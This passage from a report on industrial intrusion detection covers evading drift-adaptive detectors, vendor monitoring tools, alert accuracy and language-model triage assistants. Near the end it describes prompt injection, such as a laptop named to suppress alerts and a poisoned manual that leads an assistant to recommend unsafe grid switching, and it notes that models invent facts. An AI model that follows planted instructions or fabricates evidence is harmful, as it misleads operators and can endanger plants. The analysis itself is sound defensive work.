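No single residual comes near 2, but three in a row are enough to set off the alarm. In general, a steady residual of size r takes a little more than h/(r − k) steps to set it off, so larger residuals trigger it sooner. Raising h reduces false positives but lengthens the delay.

An intruder who knows k can keep each residual too small to raise the sum. If the intruder reduces the pump's flow so that every residual is half a centimetre, the sum stays at zero. The water in the tower then rises half a metre in 100 minutes instead of a metre, and no alarm sounds. A fixed limit on the level, or a prediction that runs several hours ahead, would eventually expose the shortfall. An intruder who controls the PLC can also falsify the readings, but the false values have to agree with every other measurement the model uses, such as the flow in the main, which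 is harder than altering one number.

Some commercial products monitor processes in a similar way, though vendors rarely publish their formulas. Nozomi Networks' process learning records variables and how they behave, and can raise an alert when a new variable appears or a known one behaves differently. McCarthy and colleagues tested another arrangement, in which the software that archives a plant's readings also checked them. They tried it in eight scenarios, including a failed door sensor, a rise in temperature and an inspection station that rejected every part. Most of these could as easily be breakdowns as attacks, so process monitoring is also useful to maintenance staff. It also means a security analyst cannot tell the cause from an alert on a sensor value alone.

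### What "adaptive" means

Plant engineers replace pumps, update software and alter schedules, so a baseline that was accurate in spring may be wrong by autumn. Specialists call this concept drift or model drift. Vendors often describe their detectors as adaptive, but the word can mean several different things.

With scheduled relearning, the operator repeats the learning period from time to time, for instance after a major overhaul. With operator-approved changes, the baseline stays fixed until a person accepts a particular new device or command as normal. Continuous updating adjusts the baseline slightly with every new observation, without anyone's approval.

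By default, Nozomi Networks' software uses a setting called "Adaptive Learning", in which the detector checks whether activity is new to the whole network instead of to each device separately. A new device that resembles the installed ones raises no alert, and neither does a new connection that resembles known ones. The "Strict" setting reports every departure from learned behaviour, but maintaining it requires some knowledge of the plant. The default spares a large site many pointless alerts, but it might also miss an intruder's laptop if the plant already has several of the same kind.

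Continuous updating has a weakness that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose the detector tracks the water pressure behind the pump and updates its baseline every day by this rule:

new baseline = old baseline + α × (reading − old baseline)

The rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading. Now let the pressure fall steadily by an amount d each day. Each morning, a fraction 1 − α of the previous day's gap between reading and baseline is left, and the day's fall adds d to it. The gap stops growing when these two effects balance:

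gap = (1 − α) × gap + d, which gives gap = d/α

With α = 0.1 and a fall of 0.02 bar a day, the gap never exceeds 0.2 bar, even after 100 days, when the pressure has dropped by 2 bar. If this gap feeds the running sum with k = 0.5 as before, the sum stays at zero. The same is true of any drift up to α × k, or 0.05 bar a day. A detector with a fixed baseline and the same k and h would raise the alarm on day 39, when the pressure had fallen by 0.78 bar.

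The baseline absorbs a slow loss of pressure in the same way whether a pump is wearing out or an intruder is turning it down a little every day. A smaller α makes slow drift easier to catch, but the detector then takes longer to adjust to legitimate changes. If a new pump raises the pressure by 1 bar overnight, the gap falls below 0.5 bar after about a week with α = 0.1, but only after about ten weeks with α = 0.01. Scheduled relearning involves a similar compromise. If engineers reset the baseline to the current reading every ten days, the gap also stops growing at about 0.2 bar.

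Operators can limit the damage by keeping an old baseline for comparison, or by setting fixed engineering limits that don't change as the model learns. Both methods bring back some of the alerts that adaptation was supposed to remove, because the worn pump will trigger them too, although operators may want to know about the wear.

### Who approves changes to the baseline

According to the manuals for two widely sold products, it is mainly people who decide what the software treats as normal after the learning period. Darktrace describes a more automatic system.

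| Product | End of the learning period | New behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nozomi Networks, dynamic setting | Automatic, separately for each device and network segment | Alert; an operator confirms or deletes the new item |
| Microsoft Defender for IoT | A person turns learning mode off; later stages follow automatically | Alert; an analyst can mark the activity as authorised |
| Darktrace | None, because learning is continuous | Alert if suspicious; no approval step described |

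Nozomi Networks' *Manage network learning* describes software that shows unknown devices and links in red or orange on a map of the network. The operator selects one, chooses "Learn" or "Delete", and saves the change. For planned work, the operator can also turn off alerts for new variables and values. This avoids many false positives, but the software then monitors the process less closely at a time when outside technicians may be on site.

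Microsoft leaves it to a user with a security analyst's or administrator's account to decide what counts as normal. Its training unit *Describe the processes to fine-tune and create a baseline* tells analysts to review alerts every day during the learning period and to select "learn" when an alert turns out to be mistaken. After that, similar traffic raises no further alert. A wrong selection can therefore permanently hide an intruder's connection, and the person making it may know much more about networks than about pumps. If a new write command appears at a pumping station, for example, the analyst would have to call the station to find out whether it came from a contractor installing equipment or from somebody who had stolen the contractor's password.

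Darktrace says its AI "continuously learns your operational environment" but does not say who, if anyone, approves changes. It also gives no update rule, so the drift calculation shows a general risk of continuous updating but not how exposed this product is. An operator considering such a tool could ask how long it takes to treat a slow change as normal, and whether an older baseline remains available.

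Changes can also come from the vendor. Dragos sends its customers new detection rules and other updates every week, which it says let defences evolve without manual tuning. For customers who buy its managed service, Dragos staff also tune the platform as the plant changes. That can help a small utility with no security analyst, but it means that people who do not work at the plant decide some of what counts as normal.

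### CyberSentry, a government deployment

Vendors publish few details about named customers. Darktrace quotes an IT manager in energy and utilities who reports that the product quickly "learned" the network, but it names neither the manager nor the company. The US government has documented more about CyberSentry, a programme in which CISA monitors the networks of companies that run critical infrastructure.

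According to CISA's *CyberSentry Factsheet* (2023), participation in CyberSentry is voluntary and free, but open only to a limited number of operators that face unusual risk from sophisticated attackers. Each partner must give the agency access to detailed network traffic. The sensors cover both IT and OT.

In its December 2024 inventory of its AI systems, CISA described the programme's use of unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The software combines data from different sources and highlights possible anomalies. CISA's analysts examine these on a dashboard, together with the results of fixed rules, and decide what might deserve an alert. The software has observe-only authority, and an analyst must pass any warning to the partner that operates the plant before anyone can act on it. The inventory listed this AI at the "initiation" stage of development, while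 a similar system for federal agencies' networks was already in operation.

CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage* reports that CyberSentry found an infected operator's screen at one partner and, separately, logins that crossed a network unencrypted because of a wrong setting. IT Brew's *Experts urge action on OT as key partnerships face expiration* (2025) reports that in 2022 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which analysed data for the programme, found Chinese surveillance cameras hidden in American infrastructure systems. Neither source credits machine learning with these discoveries. Fixed rules can find unencrypted logins, and signatures can find many infections, so these cases are stronger evidence for monitoring in general than for AI.

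The programme also depends on people to analyse its sensor data. Livermore's contract ran out on 20 July 2025, and its analysts stopped work that day. Cybersecurity Dive reported that fewer experts were analysing the data, and CISA told CyberScoop that its review of the contract had not affected CyberSentry's daily operations. IT Brew's report that the sensors were still in place but nobody was allowed to read them therefore seems too broad. CISA's proposed budget for 2027 would cut the programme's funding by 75%. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency still called CyberSentry "a key capability" and attributed the saving to better technology.

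## How accurate detection is, and why alerts go to people

In CyberSentry, the software highlights anomalies, and CISA's analysts check them before anyone warns a plant. This checking is hard to avoid because attacks are rare, so almost all of a detector's alerts can be false even if it classifies almost every event correctly.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a plant's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

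| | Events a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is the detector's precision:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Catching all ten hostile events instead of 9.9 would barely change this result, because harmless events produce nearly all the alerts. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to about ten a day. The detector could then wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

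This detector still classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, so high accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the alerts are. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* reports accuracies of 90% to 99% for detectors that combine several methods, and false-positive rates of 0.8% to 2.1% in controlled tests. In the example plant, those rates would produce 8,000 to 21,000 false alerts a day.

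The burden also depends on how often a detector makes a decision. Blakely (2026) calculates in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that a detector that judges the state of a process every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so an error rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day. An engineer could check that many, but if an intruder attacked the plant once a year, the engineer would check about a thousand false alarms between attacks.

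### Results on the standard test data

Researchers usually test detectors on recordings from small-scale plants that they themselves have attacked. One of the most popular recordings comes from a miniature gas pipeline with a pump, a valve and a pressure sensor. Attacks make up 22% of its 274,628 Modbus packets, compared with 0.001% of the events in the example above.

For *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on this recording. It learned from about 48,000 attack packets and reached a precision of 99.8% and a recall (the share of attack packets caught) of 98.7%. These scores imply a false alert on roughly 1 in 1,800 harmless packets. At that rate, the example plant would get about 550 false alerts a day for ten true ones, and the same detector's precision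 would drop from 99.8% to about 2%.

The random forest also needed far more examples of attacks than any operator has. With 5,000 attack packets in training, recall fell to about 0.44. Three samples were enough for the model to learn one kind of attack, probably because that attack used a Modbus function code that never occurs in normal operation. A simple rule could catch that attack too. For attacks that falsified sensor readings, recall rose only as the researchers added more samples, which suggests that the model was memorising particular attacks.

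Wolsing and colleagues also tested four detectors of the more common kind, which learn only from normal operation, on recordings from three water systems. The best known system is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant. Its recording covers seven days of normal operation, then four days with 36 attacks. The recordings from the other two systems, WADI and BATADAL, contain 14 and 12 attacks.

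The simplest of the four detectors, MinMax, learns the highest and lowest value of each sensor, widens that range by a margin and raises an alert when a reading falls outside it. Another, Invariant, searches for relations that always hold, such as a tank's level rising while its inlet valve is open. Each detector has settings that someone must choose, such as MinMax's margin. Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each detector and recording, and compared the scores with those the detectors' inventors had published. One of the scores is F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high.

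| Detector and recording | Measure | Published score | Median over random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax, SWaT | F1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MinMax, WADI | F1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Invariant, SWaT | Recall | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Invariant, WADI | Recall | 0.47 | 0.20 |

MinMax performed about as well as its published scores suggested. Invariant's published scores were well above what an operator could expect, and Wolsing and colleagues infer that its inventors had tuned the settings. A third detector, TABOR, had an F1 of 0.79 on SWaT with the best settings, but a median of only 0.15. Its best result was slightly worse than an average result for MinMax, which only checks readings against two limits.

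An operator with no recorded attacks cannot tune a detector in this way, and borrowing settings does not solve the problem. Wolsing and colleagues took the ten combinations that worked best on one recording and used them on another, where those combinations did no better on average than random ones.

### Why laboratory scores flatter detectors

*SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed industrial detectors up to 2021. Researchers tested each detector on an average of 1.3 datasets. Two-thirds of the papers used no public dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. SWaT and the gas pipeline recording appeared in a fifth of the papers, so a method that suits those two small plants can look like progress for the whole field.

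There are also few attacks. SWaT's operators ran each attack only once, so the recording cannot show whether a detector finds a given type of attack reliably or only by chance. New types of attack are even harder to detect. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* reports that one detector from 2015 caught 99% to 100% of attacks with known patterns but only 73% of new ones.

Scoring methods can distort the results further. Many researchers score every second of a recording separately, so long attacks count for more than short ones. Suppose a recording has nine attacks of ten minutes and one of five hours. A detector that finds only the long one misses nine attacks out of ten, yet gets a recall of 0.77 because it flags 300 of the 390 attack minutes. SWaT contains one attack much longer than the rest, and Wolsing and colleagues suspect that it explains some sudden jumps in the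 scores. Scoring by the second can also be too harsh. A detector that raised a single alert early in the five-hour attack would score close to zero, though that alert might be all an operator needs. And because a process can take time to settle after an attack ends, alerts from that period may count as false.

Whether a change improves a detector can depend on what researchers count as normal. In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), one change to a detector's model lowered its average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, from 0.573 to 0.452 with one normal reference. With another, the same change raised it to 0.593.

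The normal data may also be incomplete. Wolsing and colleagues cut the training data step by step and found that scores often held steady and then fell suddenly, which suggests that a single missing event can cause much of the drop. Half the data was enough for nearly the best results on SWaT and BATADAL, but on WADI some detectors seemed to need more data than the whole recording contained. An engineer installing a detector cannot easily tell whether the plant's data is sufficient.

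### Tests with data from real equipment

Operators rarely share recordings from working plants. *NoBOOM*, a collection of chemical-process data for testing detectors, is unusual because it includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. *NoBOOM* takes the view that simulated data is generally no substitute for real data.

Two studies from 2026 measured the difference between a simulator and real equipment. Both used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detection methods on the simulator and on a small distillation plant in Germany. The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the distillation data, where no method scored above 0.718.

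They give three physical reasons. Real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than simulated ones. Real faults, such as a slowly clogging pipe, developed gradually, while the simulator's faults began abruptly. And the plant's controllers partly compensated for a fault, so the fault appeared first in the controllers' actions and only later in the temperature or pressure they were holding steady. The simulator may also be too easy, since Hartung and colleagues cite a neural network that scored above 0.93 on it without training.

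Even the score of 0.532 may overstate how accurate detection is. In one of the distillation datasets, 41% of the test period was anomalous, so an alarm that never switched off would have an ordinary F1 of 0.58. Hartung and colleagues used a variant of F1 that compares whole intervals, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but operators need to detect attacks that are much rarer than that.

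Hartung and colleagues studied faults, while Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, studied simulated attacks. He took records from a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 measured channels, and altered them as an intruder might. Before looking at any results, he limited false alarms to 0.1% of normal samples, or about three a day. He then ran 11 detectors with thresholds set to that limit. The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector of each type flagged, for five of the nine alterations. The classical detectors use older statistical and machine-learning methods.

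| Alteration | Sodium loop: classical | Sodium loop: neural | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drifts and drops out | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop becomes unstable | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Small, plausible set-point changes | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Flow oscillates | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Old readings replace live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

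On the real loop, at least one classical detector flagged every altered sample in seven of the nine cases, though it may not have been the same one each time. That is a strong result at such a low rate of false alarms. One of these detectors measures how quickly readings change, so it could not detect a sensor that an intruder had shifted by a fixed amount. The neural networks never flagged more than 12% of the altered samples, though even a tenth could be enough to alert someone. All the detectors failed when Blakely replayed old readings, which look normal because they were recorded during normal operation.

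An ordinary limit alarm, which goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range, raised no false alarms but missed most alterations until they were extreme.

Hartung and colleagues found that neural networks did better than classical methods on real data, but Blakely found the opposite. The disagreement may come from tuning, because they searched for good settings for each method, while Blakely set up his neural networks once and didn't adjust them. His loop also ran steadily almost all the time, and he expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

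Blakely's study is closer to a field trial than the testbed scores are, but he imitated the intruder by altering the records afterwards, so the loop's controllers never reacted to it. He also tested the detectors on the same period they had trained on, so false alarms could be more frequent on new data. The imitation intruder did not adapt to the detectors. Neither study used network traffic, so operators cannot use either one to estimate how many false alerts to expect from the device lists and command baselines that commercial products learn.

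### What "99% false positives" means

The best-known figure on false alerts comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The figure is one lead analyst's unmeasured estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In the survey, one participant reported a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

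Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these alerts to what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly finds the condition it was looking for, but the cause is legitimate or the organisation has decided to live with it. So the analyst did not mean that the tools were wrong 99% of the time. For example, a tool may report every computer with an outdated version of Java at a company that already knows about them. Other alerts were plainly mistaken. One customer sold a kind of folding table, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

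The distinction may help explain why an earlier interview study, which Alahmadi and colleagues discuss, found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem. It also affects the remedy. Better software might recognise the folding table, but the Java alerts will continue until the company updates its computers or sets the tool to ignore them.

The SOCs in this study served mostly security, defence and aerospace organisations, and only two survey participants used tools based on machine learning. The figure therefore doesn't show how often AI is wrong in a power station. The number of alerts can still be very large. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day.

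For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect plants. They found that the interviewees often struggled with work beyond detecting anomalies, such as diagnosing the cause of an alarm, and had little trust in vendors' technology. In earlier slides, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) also listed regulatory requirements as a barrier to adopting AI.

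### Faults, maintenance and attacks can look alike

Diagnosis is difficult because a worn pump, a technician's test and an intruder can all slow the filling of the water tower in the same way. Several of Blakely's imitation attacks are just as ambiguous. Ageing sensors also drift and drop out, and his small set-point changes were meant to pass for an operator's own. The classical detectors flagged both perfectly, but only as departures from normal. To find the cause, someone would have to inspect the sensor or ask the operator on shift.

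This creates a second base-rate problem that a better detector cannot solve. Suppose the plant has one fault or unannounced maintenance job a week and one attack every five years. A detector that flags every unusual event and nothing else would raise 260 harmless alerts for each attack, so fewer than 1 in 200 alerts would concern an intruder.

A second detector helps less than its error rate suggests, for the same reason. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless events and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only one harmless event in a million. In the example plant, requiring both to agree would then produce about one false alert and nearly ten true ones a day, a precision of about 90%. But a contractor who plugs in a laptop and restarts a pump may well set off both. If a tenth of the first detector's false alerts also trigger the second, 100 false alerts a day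 remain and precision is about 9%.

Analysts can often tell the technician from the intruder faster by using information from outside the network, such as a maintenance calendar (if people keep it up to date), a second sensor or a phone call to the pumping station. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about investigating a large amount of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either.

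### Whether explanations help

Software can at least show which readings led to an alert. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a University of Bristol team added explanations to two detectors and tested them on SWaT. One detector was a neural network and the other a statistical method that looks for rare values. Between them they flagged all but one of 41 attacks. (Wolsing and colleagues count 36 in SWaT.) The article gives no false-positive rate, but accepting alerts from either detector means accepting the false alerts of both, so the high catch rate came with some loss of precision.

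For the explanations, the team used four existing methods. The best known, SHAP, divides an anomaly score among the readings that produced it. Suppose a detector scores the water works at 1 when the tower's level and the flow in the main are both normal, and at 9 with today's readings. With only the level changed to today's value the score is 3, and with only the flow changed it is 5. SHAP averages what each reading adds over the possible orders of changing them:

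level: ((3 − 1) + (9 − 5)) / 2 = 3

flow: ((5 − 1) + (9 − 3)) / 2 = 5

Together these account for the full rise of 8, and the engineer knows to look at the flow first. This can save time in a plant with hundreds of sensors. SHAP explains only the detector's score, so it doesn't show whether the flow fell because of a leak, a closed valve or an intruder.

Communications of the ACM quotes outside experts who expect such explanations to help operators make decisions, but it reports no trial with operators. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* cites studies in which explanations made SOC analysts more confident and helped them set priorities, but adds that the link with correct decisions is less clear. Greater confidence does not help if the alert is wrong. Only two of the ten recent industrial detectors that the review compared included explanations.

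Analysts can judge an alarm correctly without being able to say why. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a SOC judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right about 83% of the alarms but could seldom give a correct justification. The percentage is uncertain with only 12 people, but the result suggests that much of the skill is tacit knowledge of the network. An explanation that lists the most unusual readings would not give a newcomer that knowledge.

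### What authority such accuracy can justify

Whether software should act on an alert by itself depends on its precision and on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the loss that a correct block prevents and C the cost of a wrong one. If the only alternative is to do nothing, blocking is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

At a precision of 1%, L must be more than 99 times C. Quarantining a suspicious e-mail could meet that condition because a mistake does little harm, but dropping a command to a pump often will not. Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking suspicious traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack. The case for blocking at once is even weaker if a person can check the alert before the damage is done.

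For anomalies in general, the measured accuracy supports the two lowest levels of authority, at which the detector only observes or recommends. Letting it act once a person approves is also defensible if that person has time to find out what happened. The strongest case for letting it act alone is a narrow rule that very rarely matches harmless activity, such as one that flags a function code no device in the plant uses. Even then, the operator would have to measure how often the rule misfires in that plant, since a contractor's diagnostic tool might use the code once a year.

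People can also fail to act on a correct alert. Alahmadi and colleagues recall that in 2013 a detection tool at the American retailer Target found malware that intruders had installed and raised a high-risk alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

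## Language models in alert triage and investigation

To find out what caused an alert, an analyst usually has to search several sources, such as the equipment inventory, the maintenance calendar and reports on known attackers. A language model can do much of this searching and write up the results. This can shorten the time a person spends on each false alert, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alerts.

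### From an alert to a draft

Suppose the detector at the water works reports that an unfamiliar laptop has sent a stop command to the pump's PLC. The assistant's software passes the alert to a language model, along with a description of the databases the model may search. The model writes queries, for example to find when the laptop first appeared or which other devices it has contacted. The software runs them and returns the results to the model as text. Analysts can also type requests. Dragos' *The AI That Actually Knows OT*, a sales brochure, gives this example: "Create a timeline of notifications on the source and destination assets."

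Manuals and reports are often too long to give to the model whole. A common solution is retrieval-augmented generation. CISA's *AI Stack Overview* describes how it works in Logging Made Easy, the agency's package for collecting logs and investigating alerts. The software splits documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model with the question. In Logging Made Easy, the passages come from the package's own documentation, so they can help the model answer questions about the software but not about the pump.

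The model then drafts an explanation, which might say that the laptop appeared at 9.12 that morning, that its network card matches a pump contractor's equipment, and that the calendar shows no visit. It ranks the alert as urgent and proposes phoning the pumping station before blocking the laptop at the firewall. The analyst reads the draft, checks what she can and decides what to do.

Language models help most where expertise is scarce. Dragos aims its assistant partly at IT staff and plant engineers who are new to OT security. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint notes that a town may depend on a type of equipment with only a dozen units in existence. Nobody could afford to develop security tools for so few machines, but he expects AI agents to make such custom work practical.

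### What the products can read and change

Dragos released EmberAI in June 2026 as part of its monitoring platform. Nozomi Networks offers Vantage IQ inside Vantage, the cloud service customers use to manage their sensors. Darktrace introduced its Cyber AI Analyst in 2019. *Force Multiply Your Security Team with Agentic AI* (Metcalf, 2025), written by a marketing director at Darktrace, describes the current version. The table compares the three products with CISA's tool.

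| Product | Can read | Can change | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos EmberAI | Assets, vulnerabilities, network activity, Dragos's threat reports | No actions on the network described; writes summaries and advice | Inside the customer's Dragos Platform |
| Nozomi Vantage IQ | Assets, vulnerabilities, sensors and alerts in Vantage | Gives advice only, under the vendor's terms | In the cloud; other companies may process some prompts |
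| Darktrace Cyber AI Analyst | Network, cloud, e-mail and OT data, other vendors' alerts | Can carry out responses without human input | On site or in the cloud |
| CISA Logging Made Easy | Alerts, vulnerabilities, its own documentation | No actions on the network described | On the user's own server; cloud models optional |

As their vendors describe them, EmberAI and Vantage IQ could mislead an analyst about the laptop but could not block it. As Metcalf describes it, Cyber AI Analyst has the highest level of authority for at least some responses, so a mistake in its investigation could affect the network before anyone reads the summary.

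Vendors' promises about where data goes need careful reading. Dragos says customer data never leaves the customer's environment, because EmberAI runs in a deployment the customer already controls. But Dragos (2026) also offers, in its technical specifications, to host the platform's central servers in its own cloud. The specifications don't mention EmberAI, so a customer who chose that option would have to ask whether "environment" includes Dragos's cloud. The launch announcement doesn't name EmberAI's underlying model.

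Accounts conflict on whether Vantage IQ, Nozomi Networks' AI assistant, sends data to outside processors. Techzine's *Nozomi introduces AI assistant for OT and IoT security* describes a private AI for organisations that want to avoid external data processing. According to Nozomi's product manual, *Assistant*, some features send prompts to outside processors. The company says that it anonymises the data first and that the processors do not store it. Customers can turn off external processing, but they lose some features. Anonymising may hide which plant a prompt concerns, but a prompt about controllers with weak passwords still describes the weakness.

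The manual also states that customer data never trains any model, but Nozomi Networks' *AI Analytics to Keep SOC Teams Focused on What Matters Most* advertises an assistant "trained on your environment". The advertisement most likely uses "trained" loosely to describe a model that looks up the customer's data when someone asks a question.

CISA's tool keeps users' questions on site by default, because its chat model runs on their own server without an internet connection. The model is very small for a language model, with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and takes up less than a gigabyte. Users who want more capable analysis can install a larger model or connect to one in the cloud, but connecting to a cloud model sends their questions off site.

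### What the vendors claim about performance

Dragos claims that EmberAI cuts triage and investigation "from hours to minutes" and lets every analyst perform like an OT expert from the first day. Its brochure gives no measurements for either claim. The customer quoted on the Dragos product page, a water manager in Juneau, Alaska, praises the visibility he gained from the wider platform and doesn't mention EmberAI.

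Metcalf says Cyber AI Analyst carried out 90 million investigations in 2024, passed 3 million incidents to people and rated fewer than 500,000 as critical. He equates this with 42 million hours of human work, or 28 minutes per investigation. That averages about 4,200 hours for each of almost 10,000 customers, roughly what two full-time analysts work in a year. The advertised "up to 30" analysts must therefore describe an unusually large customer. He also reports that South Coast Water District, a utility, now discovers incidents in minutes instead of hours.

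Darktrace's claim of 90% fewer false positives cannot be judged without knowing how many real attacks the software dismissed. A filter that discarded 90% of alerts at random would remove about 90% of the false positives and the same share of alerts about real attacks.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) found that 72% of teams already running AI in their SOC reported cutting investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them. The survey of 250 people covers security teams in general and comes from Prophet Security, another vendor.

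### Why the models mostly sit above the plant

CISA places language models mainly at Purdue levels 4 and 5, but the data they analyse can come from much lower levels. Dragos (2026) recommends, in a brochure for its platform, monitoring levels 1 to 3 and the buffer zone above them. The model works on a copy of that data, so it can run far from the equipment, even on the other side of a data diode.

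Response time is one reason to have language models assist analysts rather than approve control messages. A PLC completes its cycle in milliseconds, while Dragos promises answers from EmberAI "in seconds". Waiting for a language model to approve each message would delay commands to a pump, but an analyst can wait a few seconds for a draft.

Even in the SOC, a faster draft speeds up only part of the response. If an assistant cuts the time needed to interpret an alert from 30 minutes to five, the other steps still take as long as before. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, argues that operators should measure the whole time from the start of an incident to its containment.

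| Step | Without assistant (minutes) | With assistant (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 | 1 |
| Gather records and interpret them | 30 | 5 |
| Reach the plant | 10 | 10 |
| Get approval | 15 | 15 |
| Contain and confirm | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 66 | 41 |

Interpretation takes 83% less time, but the response as a whole takes only 38% less because the other steps depend on people answering the phone and agreeing to act.

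Testing is also harder close to the equipment. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation, short testing windows, old equipment and vendors' secrecy about their models among the conditions that laboratory research tends to ignore. They conclude that defences which need frequent retraining or intrusive tests are hard to deploy in a plant. A language model needs many tests because its answers vary. A team would need about 300 consecutive tests without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the model makes one in fewer than 1% of cases, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model. A SOC can run them at any time on stored alerts, but a plant may have to wait months for an outage to test anything that could interrupt control.

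The review draws on 226 sources from searches up to January 2026, so it predates EmberAI. Of these, 157 concern new capabilities for attack and defence, while only 40 concern who stays in control when something goes wrong. Thapa and colleagues warn that such counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often incidents happen.

Language models can invent facts, which is another reason to keep them away from equipment controls. A model may write that a contractor had booked a visit when the calendar contains no such entry. Metcalf points out that errors can grow when a model feeds its own output into its next step. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole investigation is right only 82% of the time. Giving the model real records reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the model can misread a record or write a query that searches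 the wrong week. Vantage IQ can return tables taken straight from the database, which are easier to check than prose. In the SOC, an invented visit might lead an analyst to close a genuine alert. If the same model controlled the pump, nobody would have a chance to notice the mistake before the model acted on it.

Some plants run an AI assistant on site. Cisco offers one for industrial networks that gives staff predefined prompts and step-by-step repair instructions. It diagnoses network faults rather than intrusions, and a person carries out the repair.

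### Hostile text in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in something the model will read, such as an e-mail, file name, log entry or document. This is called prompt injection. An intruder at the water works could name the laptop "approved-scanner-ignore-alerts". A person would find that odd, but a model might repeat it as fact or follow it as an instruction.

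Thapa and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which an electricity transmission company uses a vendor's assistant for triage and maintenance planning. The assistant searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. During a stressful incident, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays recovery. The attacker never needs access to the control system, because the operator carries out the action.

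Metcalf says rival products built around generative AI can invent facts and are vulnerable to prompt injection. Cyber AI Analyst also contains language models, including DEMIST-2, which assesses the names of computers. DEMIST-2 is an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for comparison instead of writing a reply. It therefore cannot follow a hidden instruction, although an attacker could still choose a name that resembles harmless ones. This supports part of Metcalf's argument, but he gives no test results and doesn't explain how the product writes its summaries.

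Limiting what the model can do makes a successful injection less harmful. Thapa and colleagues recommend read-only modes, narrow permissions and a separation between software that advises and software that acts. An operator can undo that separation by adding a connection. For example, the Dragos Platform can link to an outside AI model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to data and tools. If an operator also gave that model access to the firewall, text planted in a log could lead it to change a firewall rule. Dragos's promises about EmberAI would not cover the data the outside model received.

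### How SOCs use AI

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning in their SOC. Only 36% had made it a defined part of their work, while 43% used it informally. Informal use was 40% in the previous year's survey, according to Crowley's *How to Implement an AI Security Operations Center (AI SOC)*. Crowley describes analysts choosing tools individually, often without rules for checking the output.

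Informal use can also expose an infrastructure operator's data. An analyst who pastes an alert into a public chatbot may disclose device addresses or part of the network's layout, whatever protections the company's approved product offers. Thapa and colleagues call unapproved use "shadow AI" and suggest that operators offer staff an approved alternative with logging and access control. The survey doesn't show how much of the informal use is unapproved.

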